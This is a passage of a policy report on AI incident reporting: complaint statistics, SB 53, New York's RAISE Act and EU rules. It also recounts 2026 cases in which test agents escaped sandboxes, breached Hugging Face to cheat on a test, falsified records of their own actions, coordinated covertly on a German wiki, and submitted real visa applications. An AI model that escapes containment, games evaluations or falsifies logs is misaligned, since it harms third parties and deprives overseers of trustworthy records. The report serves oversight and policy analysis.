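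Raising β protects against groups that report more than average, but makes silent groups harder to find. Dai and colleagues consider under-reporting a separate problem that the reports in the database cannot solve alone, and point to research that estimates it, including in residents' reports to city authorities. Another option is to make reporting easier for people who would otherwise stay silent. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended more face-to-face help, more social workers and possibly a national phone line for advocacy groups.

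The test also requires data on who uses the system or is subject to it. Dai and colleagues could get these data from public records of vaccinations and mortgage applications. No such record exists for most chatbots, and a company may not know which of its users are disabled or what language they speak at home. If disabled people were 35% of claimants in the worked example instead of 20%, the limit would be 52.5% of reports and the flag would be false.

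Dai and colleagues suggest estimating the shares with standard statistical methods and updating them as the population changes. For a public benefit, the authority could ask the agency for its totals, as the Australian ombudsman did for the debt notices. For a private product, it might have to use a survey or require the company to supply figures.

Duplicate reports can make one person's complaint look like a pattern. Ms M, a complainant in Glenn's report, contacted Centrelink at least eight times about one debt. In the worked example, a disabled claimant who filed nine reports at the start would raise the score to 1.7^9, or about 119, and trigger a flag alone. The calculation assumes that each report is independent, so an authority should link reports about the same case before running the test.

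Counting people is not always enough, though. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* asks whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many, and how to count harm from one model used in separate products. For this test, 50 people harmed by the same faulty update should count as 50 reports, because the authority wants to know whom the fault affects. An engineer counting faults to fix would record only one. A database can serve both purposes if it stores the people and the suspected common cause separately.

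Publicity affects who complains as well as how many do. Mr R, another complainant in Glenn's report, checked his online account on 2 January 2017 after seeing news coverage. He found two letters about a supposed discrepancy, and the deadline for answering them had already passed. He complained to the ombudsman two days later. The news had brought a genuine complaint to light, so an authority would be wrong to dismiss it as a product of media attention.

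Publicity is less likely to distort a test based on each group's share of complaints than one based on a simple count. If news coverage doubles complaints from every group, the shares stay the same. But a television report about disabled claimants could raise their share even if the scoring tool hasn't changed. To check for this, an authority could ask people how they heard about the complaint form, record when the harm happened as well as when they complained, and see whether the pattern existed before the broadcast.

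Mass complaints can overwhelm the staff who read them and distort the statistics. The CFPB partly blamed AI tools for its surge in complaints. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues share the Frontier Model Forum's concern about broad reporting rules and would make reports compulsory only for narrowly defined, severe events. This would limit what companies have to send, but it would not stop members of the public, or firms acting for thousands of them, from filing machine-written complaints.

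Dai and colleagues can calculate how false reports weaken the conclusions. Suppose the unharmed members of a group report 1.5 times as often as the average person in the whole population. A flag at β = 1.5 is then no evidence that the system harmed anyone in the group. The authority could get a rough estimate of the false-report rate by checking a random sample of complaints against case records.

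Deleting every complaint with similar wording would be a mistake, because a legal advice centre may use one template for 300 clients with the same valid grievance, and a chatbot may help someone who cannot write a formal letter. The authority could cluster similar texts, confirm that each one comes from a real person with a real case, and run the test with and without them. If a group is over-represented only when the template complaints are included, the reason may be that one organisation helped many of its members complain.

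### What pooled complaints leave out

Combining complaints cannot reveal a harm that nobody notices, however many people it affects. Job applicants who don't know that a tool wrongly ranked them too low would not complain, so their cases would be missing from the database, and an authority would have to test the tool to find the error.

A pattern in the complaints also cannot show its technical cause. If disabled claimants are over-represented, the cause may be the training data, the cut-off score, a form that has no space for fluctuating symptoms, or an official who trusts the software too much. People who received Robodebt letters could describe the missing phone number, but investigators had to examine the department's rules and legal advice to understand what was wrong with the debts.

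Better questions on the complaint form can narrow the search. Dai and colleagues note that groups need not be demographic, so a medicines regulator could test whether one batch of a drug accounts for too many reports. An ombudsman could similarly have compared people with steady and irregular earnings. With AI, an authority could record which model version each person encountered, if the deployer disclosed it. A cluster of complaints might then point to a particular update, but investigators would still need the developer's records to learn what had changed.

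## What developers must report, to whom and when

Authorities can demand a developer's records, as the FTC did in October 2026, but only after they learn that something went wrong. Reporting laws require the developer to tell them. Under all of these laws, the developer is the first to judge whether an event must be reported. If it decides not to report one, the authority will probably never hear of it.

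In a hypothetical case from early 2027, an AI company has its newest model maintain the company's own software. The model gets into a hospital's network and disrupts it, and a patient is injured. On Monday 1 March, engineers find connections to the hospital in their logs. On Friday 5 March, the company's lawyers conclude that the model caused the injury. The company must now work out whether this is a reportable incident, which authorities to tell and on which day the reporting period began.

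### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to anyone who has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).

The final text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of incident. A July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), shows that most of the definitions were wider two months before the bill passed.

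| Kind of incident | July 2025 draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, changes to or theft of a model's weights | Any case | Only if death or bodily injury results |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 100 people, or of $1 billion in damage | The same, but with more than 50 people |
| Loss of control of a model | If it causes death, injury or financial damage | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
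| Deception of the developer to get around its controls or monitoring | Any case outside a test designed to provoke it | Only if it also shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |

The first three kinds now require actual harm. The hospital case qualifies as a loss of control because the patient was hurt. If the model had instead wrecked the hospital's billing system at a cost of $10 million, the company would have had to report it under the July draft but probably not under the final law. A company whose model weights have been stolen doesn't have to report the theft until somebody gets hurt, although a warning would be most useful before then.

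The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in September 2025 that the bill's authors had narrowed it "to address opposition concerns", and listed the harm requirement among the changes. The list gives no separate safety reason for the requirement. Lowering the number of people from 100 to 50 broadened the law, but other changes to the definition of catastrophic risk narrowed it. The July draft counted damage from a "scheme, or course of conduct", while the final law counts only damage from a single incident. The law might therefore not cover a model that stole $1 billion through thousands of small frauds.

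The final law also covers fewer cyberattacks than the July draft, which included attacks that a model assisted. The model must now carry out the attack with no meaningful human oversight, so an attack that a criminal directs step by step may not be reportable, even if the damage is enormous.

The fourth kind, deception, is the only one that does not require harm. The model must deceive its own developer, rather than a user or another company, to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring. An agent that deletes its logs to hide that it has copied itself to an outside server could qualify, but one that copies itself openly might not.

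The deception must also happen outside a test designed to bring it out. This exclusion is reasonable, because researchers who run such tests would otherwise have to report every time they succeeded. A model that unexpectedly deceives its developer during an ordinary coding test could still count. But the company must also conclude that the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of a catastrophe, and its own researchers may disagree about that.

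### California's deadlines and penalties

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, but the law does not define discovery. In the hospital case, the deadline would be 16 March if discovery occurred when the company's engineers found the connections, or 20 March if it occurred when the lawyers reached their conclusion.

If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, and must still report to Cal OES within the 15 days. The 24-hour deadline applies only to events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident, which limits its use as an early warning. In September the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave the example of a company detecting that its model had helped develop a bioweapon. Read literally, the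 final definition seems to exclude that case until the weapon harms somebody. SB 53 may therefore not require the company to call the police, though a responsible one surely would.

According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for the full Assembly, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations objected even to the 15-day deadline, arguing that a company may not know all the facts by then. The law partly deals with this by letting developers amend their reports. The initial report can also be short, since none of the portal's four required questions is about the cause of the incident.

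Cal OES may pass developers' reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. The reporting section sets no deadline for reviewing them and does not require Cal OES to investigate.

Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also send Cal OES summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, even if no incident has occurred. These are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. The July draft would have required developers to publish the assessments. The summaries are confidential, and only officials with a specific need to know may see them.

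These summaries could give the state its only regular view of a model before release. But they describe risks rather than events, so a company could summarise an assessment without mentioning every time an agent escaped a test environment. The main legal constraint is that developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A summary that hid an important escape could break that rule, though Cal OES would need another source to find out.

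The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large frontier developer for each violation, including failure to report an incident. Smaller companies that train frontier models must also report incidents but do not face this fine. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue, and for the biggest developers it is a much smaller share. The business groups still called the fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before being fined.

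### California's plans for stronger rules

In State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued in September, Governor Newsom, who had signed SB 53, asked for advice on extending the law's definition of an incident to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported. SB 53's annual review requires the Department of Technology to reconsider who counts as a frontier developer, but not what counts as an incident.

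The advice, released on 18 November, recommends expanded incident reporting, safety standards set by the state, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Independent testers could weaken the company's control over the first judgment of an incident, because someone outside the company would also see what happened.

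None of this is law yet. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53, also concludes that California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

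### New York and Illinois

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill text lists the same four kinds of critical safety incident as California's law. The act covers frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.

The deadline is much shorter. *Section 1422 Reporting* (New York State Senate, 2026) requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, or of learning enough facts to support a reasonable belief that it has. In the hospital case, the company would have to report by Thursday 4 March if Monday's logs already made it reasonable to believe that the model had injured the patient. If the evidence became strong enough only on Friday, the company would have until Monday 8 March.

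The "reasonable belief" test makes it harder for a company to delay its reporting deadline by putting off a meeting with its lawyers. The company still decides when its evidence is strong enough, but the attorney general could later argue that the reporting period began earlier. As in California, a separate 24-hour deadline applies for telling a suitable authority about an imminent danger to life.

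The 72-hour limit was among the most contentious points in the negotiations, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. The legislature replaced the original act before it took effect, keeping the limit but changing the definition of an incident. The original definition also covered events that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, as Best Law Firms' *New York's RAISE Act's Implications for AI Companies* explains. The original act allowed penalties of up to $10 million for some violations, as the older text in Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026) shows.

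The maximum penalty is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. As in California, only large frontier developers face it. Only the attorney general can bring a case, and the act does not give people harmed by a model a right to sue over a missing report.

Developers send reports to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. The office opened a portal on 10 November 2026, where large frontier developers must register by 1 January, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). They must name three contacts and pay a share of the office's running costs. The office must review their incident reports and consider passing them to the attorney general, who announced an AI enforcement unit a week after the portal opened (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)).

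It can also share reports with other governments. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests using a platform that financial regulators already have. Sharing would help the state that first learns of an incident to warn the others, but it would not reveal incidents that the developer left out of its reports.

Illinois's law, SB 315, takes effect in 2027. Ziosi and colleagues describe its framework as similar to California's and inspired by it.

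### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act has a much wider idea of what is reportable. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

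Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they happened. Serious incidents include breaches of EU law meant to protect fundamental rights, and this category matters most for the people whom complaint channels serve. A hiring tool that ranks disabled applicants last could cause a serious incident by breaching EU equality law, even if nobody is injured.

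It is also the hardest item for a company to judge. A provider can usually establish that someone has died, but to report discrimination it has to conclude that its own product probably helped to break the law. It may sincerely believe that the difference between groups has a lawful explanation. An ordinary mistake in a benefit decision might not qualify, because a wrong decision does not necessarily breach a fundamental right.

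The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The latest date depends on the harm:

- 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, which affects people in several countries
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious incidents

These time limits start when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. If an employer discovers the discrimination and waits ten days to tell its supplier, the supplier may have only five days left to report it. Deployers must also inform the provider immediately, and then the authority. This gives the authority a second way to learn of the incident, though an employer accused of discrimination may be no more willing to report it than the supplier.

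A provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. It must investigate the incident, assess the risk and take corrective action, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the market surveillance authority must tell the public bodies that protect those rights.

The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the provider's report. No such deadline applies when disabled applicants complain under Article 85 about the same discrimination by the hiring tool.

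Article 73 of the EU AI Act began to apply in August 2026, but it will have little effect until the postponed rules on high-risk systems start in December 2027. Where other EU laws already require equivalent reports, as with medical devices, Article 73 adds only the duty to report breaches of fundamental-rights law.

The penalties are less direct than in the American laws. The Act's main list of fines does not name Article 73, but a provider can be fined for lacking a proper quality management system, which must include a procedure for reporting serious incidents. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. Member states can set penalties for other breaches.

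### The most capable models in the EU

Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have had a separate duty since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires providers to track and document serious incidents and to report relevant information about the incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

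Article 55 doesn't say how many days a company has to report. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models sets deadlines in days for companies that sign it. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined when the code came out in July 2025. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55 and find another way to show that it does.

Signatories promise a first report within these limits, counted from when they become aware that their model was involved:

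- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights or a model copying its own weights out
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law

The five-day category differs most clearly from the rules in California and New York, because a signatory would have to report a serious theft of weights even if nobody got hurt. If the hospital case had happened in Europe, the two-day limit might not apply, because the network was working again by the evening and the disruption would be hard to call irreversible. The signatory would still have to report the patient's injury by 16 March if it was serious.

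After the first report, the code also requires the company to send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report should describe the harm, the people affected, the chain of events and the root cause, which is far more than a company would disclose by answering Cal OES's four questions. The company reports near misses only as supporting evidence, when its monitoring has found a pattern connected to a serious incident.

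Signatories of the code agree to look for incidents outside their own logs, in sources such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They also agree to help users, downstream providers and others report incidents to the company or the authorities. A developer could therefore learn from a newspaper about a death that left no trace in its chatbot's logs, and report it to the AI Office. The company would still have to judge whether its model had contributed.

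The AI Office has been able to enforce Article 55 since August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million, so failing to report could cost it far more under EU law than under California law.

Article 55 is less clear about internal tests. A company whose model is already on the EU market would have difficulty arguing that it need not report an escape during further testing to the AI Office if the escape caused serious harm. It would have a better argument if the model that escaped was a research version it never intended to release in Europe.

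### Federal demands and voluntary guidance

No general federal law in the United States requires AI developers to report incidents. Companies that want government contracts or goodwill have good reason to meet the White House's October 2026 demand for immediate disclosure, but the demand does not by itself create a penalty for failing to report. Congress would have to pass a law to create one, or an agency would have to use a power it already has.

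The voluntary practices from NIST, NSA and CISA have the definition best suited to internal failures, because an event can count as a control incident even if it harms no one. An agent that breaks through its operator's limits in a test could qualify even if engineers stop it within a minute. But because the practices are voluntary, a company can decide that an event qualifies and still legally choose not to report it.

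Federal guidance could gain some legal force through the states. California and New York can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to their own reporting rules if its standards are equivalent or stricter. A developer that chose this route and then failed to follow the federal standard would break state law. In New York, it would also have to send the state copies of its federal reports. The option would spare companies from filing under several sets of rules, but they could still choose to follow the narrower state definitions.

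Bills before Congress would go further. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of advanced models to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and provide information on request. Officials would depend less on a company's decision to report. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, although its sponsors could reintroduce it.

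### The reporting rules compared

The table covers the reporting of incidents, not the regular summaries of risk from internal use.

| Rule and status | Trigger | Clock | Recipient | Do near misses count? | Do internal tests count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53: binding | Three kinds of actual harm, or deception that shows increased catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Cal OES; police or another suitable authority if there is imminent danger | No, apart from some deception | Yes, if the event meets the definition; not deception in a test designed to elicit it |
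| New York's RAISE Act: binding from January 2027 | Same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Office in the Department of Financial Services; police or another suitable authority if there is imminent danger | Same as California | Same as California |
| EU Article 73: binding, but with little practical effect before December 2027 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 2, 10 or 15 days | National market surveillance authority | No | Mainly tests in real-world conditions |
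| EU Article 55: binding | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | Without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No | Unclear, especially for unreleased models |
| EU code of practice: voluntary | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Same as Article 55 | Only as supporting evidence | Possibly, for example if a model copies out its own weights |
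| White House demand: no general reporting law behind it | Incidents involving advanced AI | Immediately | Federal government | No, disclosure is voluntary | Probably |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices: voluntary | Control incident, with or without harm | No legal deadline | Federal agencies | Yes | Yes |

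## Why developers miss events or do not report them

A developer's report can fail to reach an authority, or arrive too late to help, for four reasons. The company may never detect the event, may detect it only months later, may know what happened but decide that no rule requires a report, or may have reasons to withhold it. The agent incidents of 2026 include clear examples of the first three and disputed evidence of the fourth.

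### How OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, and the other was a research model it never intended to release. OpenAI ran them as agents in a sandbox, a test environment that was supposed to have no route to the open internet. Some of the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for information that would help them cheat on the test.

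The timeline draws on OpenAI's technical report about the breach and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who found out |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training left one another messages on an internal server and reached the internet | A team at OpenAI saw some of this |
| 27 June | Agents scanned OpenAI's research network, which set off an alert | OpenAI's on-call staff, who let the test continue |
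| 5–6 July | After an outage, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of the server | OpenAI's security staff, then JFrog, which makes the server's software |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, within days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent system had attacked it | The public; Hugging Face had also told law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data | OpenAI had not yet connected the attack with its own tests |
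| 19 July | A new alert led OpenAI to investigate the tests | OpenAI's security staff |
| 20 July | The two companies compared evidence and found that it matched | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | The public |

OpenAI's tools raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July, and staff investigated both times. On 5 July they took the server offline, and they fixed the weaknesses they had found. But the leaders in charge of incident response did not realise that the agents were leaving messages for one another, or why that mattered. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July. It now accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

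Agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's systems nine days before OpenAI connected them to the breach, and it did so partly by luck. The alert on 19 July concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, which had played no part in the Hugging Face breach. Without that attack, OpenAI might have taken longer to investigate.

OpenAI had also switched off the protections it uses in its products, because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. It believes those protections would have flagged the breach as unsafe. A company may therefore monitor its most dangerous tests less closely than it monitors customers' use of its products.

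Hugging Face detected the attack much faster but couldn't tell who was behind it. It used its own AI tools to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours and found that an autonomous agent system was responsible. The agents came from a developer's internal test, but Hugging Face guessed that the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards broken or an open-weight model.

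OpenAI and Hugging Face, the victim, each held part of the evidence. OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files its agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced after the attack. Hugging Face had the name of an OpenAI server in its records. It had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised what had happened, according to The Decoder. But without OpenAI's records, Hugging Face could not explain in its report how the attack began.

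A week after its announcement, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had also used accounts on four other online services. It promised to notify the services' owners directly.

### What the outside inquiry could examine

OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour. Two worked for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that OpenAI planned only the first visit, then invited the researchers back twice to answer questions and supply more data.

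OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the warning signs in May and the later attack on its own infrastructure. The researchers also agreed not to assess OpenAI's investigation or its planned fixes. According to the news site Mission Local, they could not examine whether the company had acted properly on what it knew. They could therefore describe what the agents did in July but not assess why staff let the test continue on 27 June.

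OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published findings, apart from the general scope and terms of the inquiry. METR reports that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted in the text. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

Within these limits, the researchers found that about 1,200 agents had used a shared message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Some agents had also worked out how to falsify records of their own actions, and the researchers found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. This is a problem for incident reporting because developers depend on the same transcripts to work out what happened. The researchers had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

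METR also admits that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some drafting and editing decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. In *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, says that such groups depend on the companies for access and want to stay on good terms with them. His criticism is fair, but the public learned far more from this inquiry than it would have from a company's answers to California's four-question form.

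### Which authorities OpenAI told

California's SB 53 apparently did not require OpenAI to report the breach. At a hearing in the state Assembly on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, an official at Cal OES, said that the breach "did not meet the threshold". Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the breach, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

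The law's remaining category, a model deceiving its own developer, is less straightforward. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a California State Assembly background paper for the hearing, omits this category from its summary of the reporting duty. Sixteen days after the paper, METR published evidence that agents had falsified their records because they believed an automated scorer would check them.

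SB 53 excludes deception only in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's test measured hacking skill, so the exclusion would not apply, contrary to what KQED reported. OpenAI could still have argued that the falsified records did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. California may have had grounds to ask for a report, but OpenAI would have decided first whether one was required.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the hearing it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. California's attorney general has since announced an investigation into the breach. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill, which would also have required annual outside audits, in 2024.

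The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report from OpenAI. The report concerned a German website that other OpenAI agents had taken over, not the larger breach at Hugging Face, so it is unclear whether the EU's AI Office ever received a formal report of that breach. The research model did most of the damage at Hugging Face, and the EU's reporting duty is least clear for models that a company doesn't plan to release.

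### Three companies that Claude models reached

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to start checking its own tests two days later, on 23 July. By the next day, Anthropic had found all three cases in which Claude models had got into other companies' systems, the earliest from April. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. Both companies thought the environment had no internet access, and Anthropic told the models so.

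Anthropic already had evidence of the incidents, but they went unnoticed for up to three months, although a targeted search of 141,006 test runs took only about two days. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have reviewed their transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

In one case of real harm, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another, harmful software that a model had published online ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company.

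Anthropic contacted all three organisations on 27 July and had reached two by the time it published its findings three days later. Neither had noticed anything. If they had, they would probably have suspected an ordinary hacker, since the models used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. They could have gone to the police or a cybersecurity agency, but would have had no reason to mention AI.

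More incidents of this kind seem likely. Anthropic later simulated one of the three cases and found that two newer Claude models took harmful actions substantially less often than the earlier one, but still at concerning rates.

### Twenty visa applications

Hoefer describes another Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and used that instead. It submitted one incomplete visa application in May and 19 in August. Anthropic discovered the submissions in late September and told the department on 8 October (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

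The department processed none of the applications, and an official said nobody had hacked its systems. There is no sign that the department noticed anything unusual. An incomplete application looks much the same whether it comes from a confused traveller, a prankster or an AI model. Even a suspicious clerk would have had no break-in to report to federal cybersecurity officials, and the voluntary federal channel for AI control incidents did not open until mid-October.

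Anthropic published its own account of several incidents on 9 October but gave no details about the government agencies involved, apart from the Philadelphia police. The number of visa applications became public because a State Department official told Curi and colleagues about them.

### The German website

In May 2026, agents began posting messages to each other on DseWiki, a German-language programming site that anyone can edit. They exchanged ways to cheat on tests and hide what they were doing. When a moderator started deleting the pages in June, the agents made backups.

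The public learned of this on 4 September from a Reuters story, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter). The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, had found the pages in late August while searching the web for signs of unauthorised agents. They counted more than 15,000 edits, and Euronews (2026) later reported more than 18,000 posts. About half the accounts had names that suggested a link to OpenAI.

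Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks but kept it quiet while dealing with the fallout from Hugging Face. OpenAI may have known even earlier. The researchers found that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after addresses linked to OpenAI visited the site, and inferred that employees had found the agents and shut them down. That is plausible, but the visits don't show who at the company knew or what they understood.

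Four people also told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators wanted to look more closely at this wider pattern of agent activity, but that others at the company, including legal advisers, resisted. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation. It later said it considered the episode similar to cases of misalignment it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for reporting such cases.

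OpenAI is right that no standard exists, at least in the United States. But the moderator could not have learned from an announcement about Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents were also filling the pages of DseWiki. After the Hugging Face breach, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said the company had refused to answer.

The Commission would not say when it received OpenAI's incident report about the website, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported the incident promptly or only after Reuters began asking questions.

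### Whether the victims could have complained

| Case | Did the affected party notice? | Could it tell that AI was responsible? | Where could it have reported the event at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Yes, within days | Yes, but not whose model it was | Law enforcement, which it told |
| Three companies | No, in the two cases where Anthropic reached them | Probably not | Police or a cybersecurity agency |
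| State Department | Apparently not | Probably not | Federal cybersecurity officials, but there was no break-in to report |
| DseWiki | Yes, by June | Probably, from the account names and messages | OpenAI or the police; the AI Office's public complaint form was not yet open |

The DseWiki moderator would still have trouble filing a complaint today, because the AI Office's form excludes the rules for general-purpose models and the Commission's list had no national contact in Germany.

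Anthropic disclosed both the intrusions at the three companies and the visa applications, although no victim is known to have reported either. Better complaint channels would have made little difference, since the victims apparently did not know that anything had happened. In the other two cases, Hugging Face discovered its own breach before the developer did, and Nightingale made the DseWiki episode public before OpenAI did. Fortune (2026) reports that Nightingale has since found several more websites where agents apparently built by OpenAI took unauthorised actions.

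These cases do not show how often such incidents happen, because they came to light through a company's choice to publish them or traces that agents left on somebody else's system. In July, KQED pointed out that silence from Google DeepMind, xAI and others did not mean their models had never escaped. Meta disclosed a similar incident soon afterwards. A company that publishes nothing may have safer models, or it may never have searched its logs the way Anthropic did.

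### Reasons to keep quiet

An honest incident report can be useful evidence against the company that writes it. Hoefer points out that it may describe what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor. Merken and Scarcella note that the US Justice Department could use existing fraud and computer crime laws against a company that recklessly allowed an AI system to break them. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach includes the decision to let the test continue on 27 June, which a prosecutor would want to know about in such a case.

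Discovering an incident late makes the decision to report it harder. The White House's Super Intelligence Force warned in October that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". A company that finds a five-month-old incident in its logs must choose between admitting the delay and hoping that nobody else finds out. On 7 October, Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about its model's false murder tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police criticised the company for taking about two months to detect and report the tip.

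Disclosure can also seem to invite further investigation. Anthropic told the Super Intelligence Force about its incidents on 9 October. Five days later, the FTC, whose chair also co-chairs the force, sent its demands to Anthropic and OpenAI. The FTC's investigation was already under way, so Anthropic's report did not cause it, but a rival's lawyers could still conclude that reporting incidents leads to more questions.

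Companies preparing to sell shares have even more reason to avoid bad news. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in its October filing that the government could retaliate against it for its positions on AI policy, including through investigations and enforcement. A company that fears retaliation may be reluctant to give officials a detailed record of its failures.

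### Reasons to disclose

Anthropic nevertheless published its October incidents 17 days before that filing. Hiding them could have been riskier, because investors who discover that a company withheld important facts may sue. Once a company is publicly traded, it must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, as Merken and Scarcella explain. Laws in all 50 states also require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal data. Those laws could force a company to disclose some agent incidents, but probably not the visa applications.

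Disclosure can also bring help quickly. OpenAI and Hugging Face identified the source of the attack on the day they compared evidence, and OpenAI's reports to JFrog helped it fix software that other companies use. Anthropic might not have found its three intrusions for months if OpenAI had kept quiet. But much of this benefit went to other companies, while OpenAI bore most of the burden of lawsuits, investigations and bad publicity. A company acting only in its own interest would therefore disclose too little.

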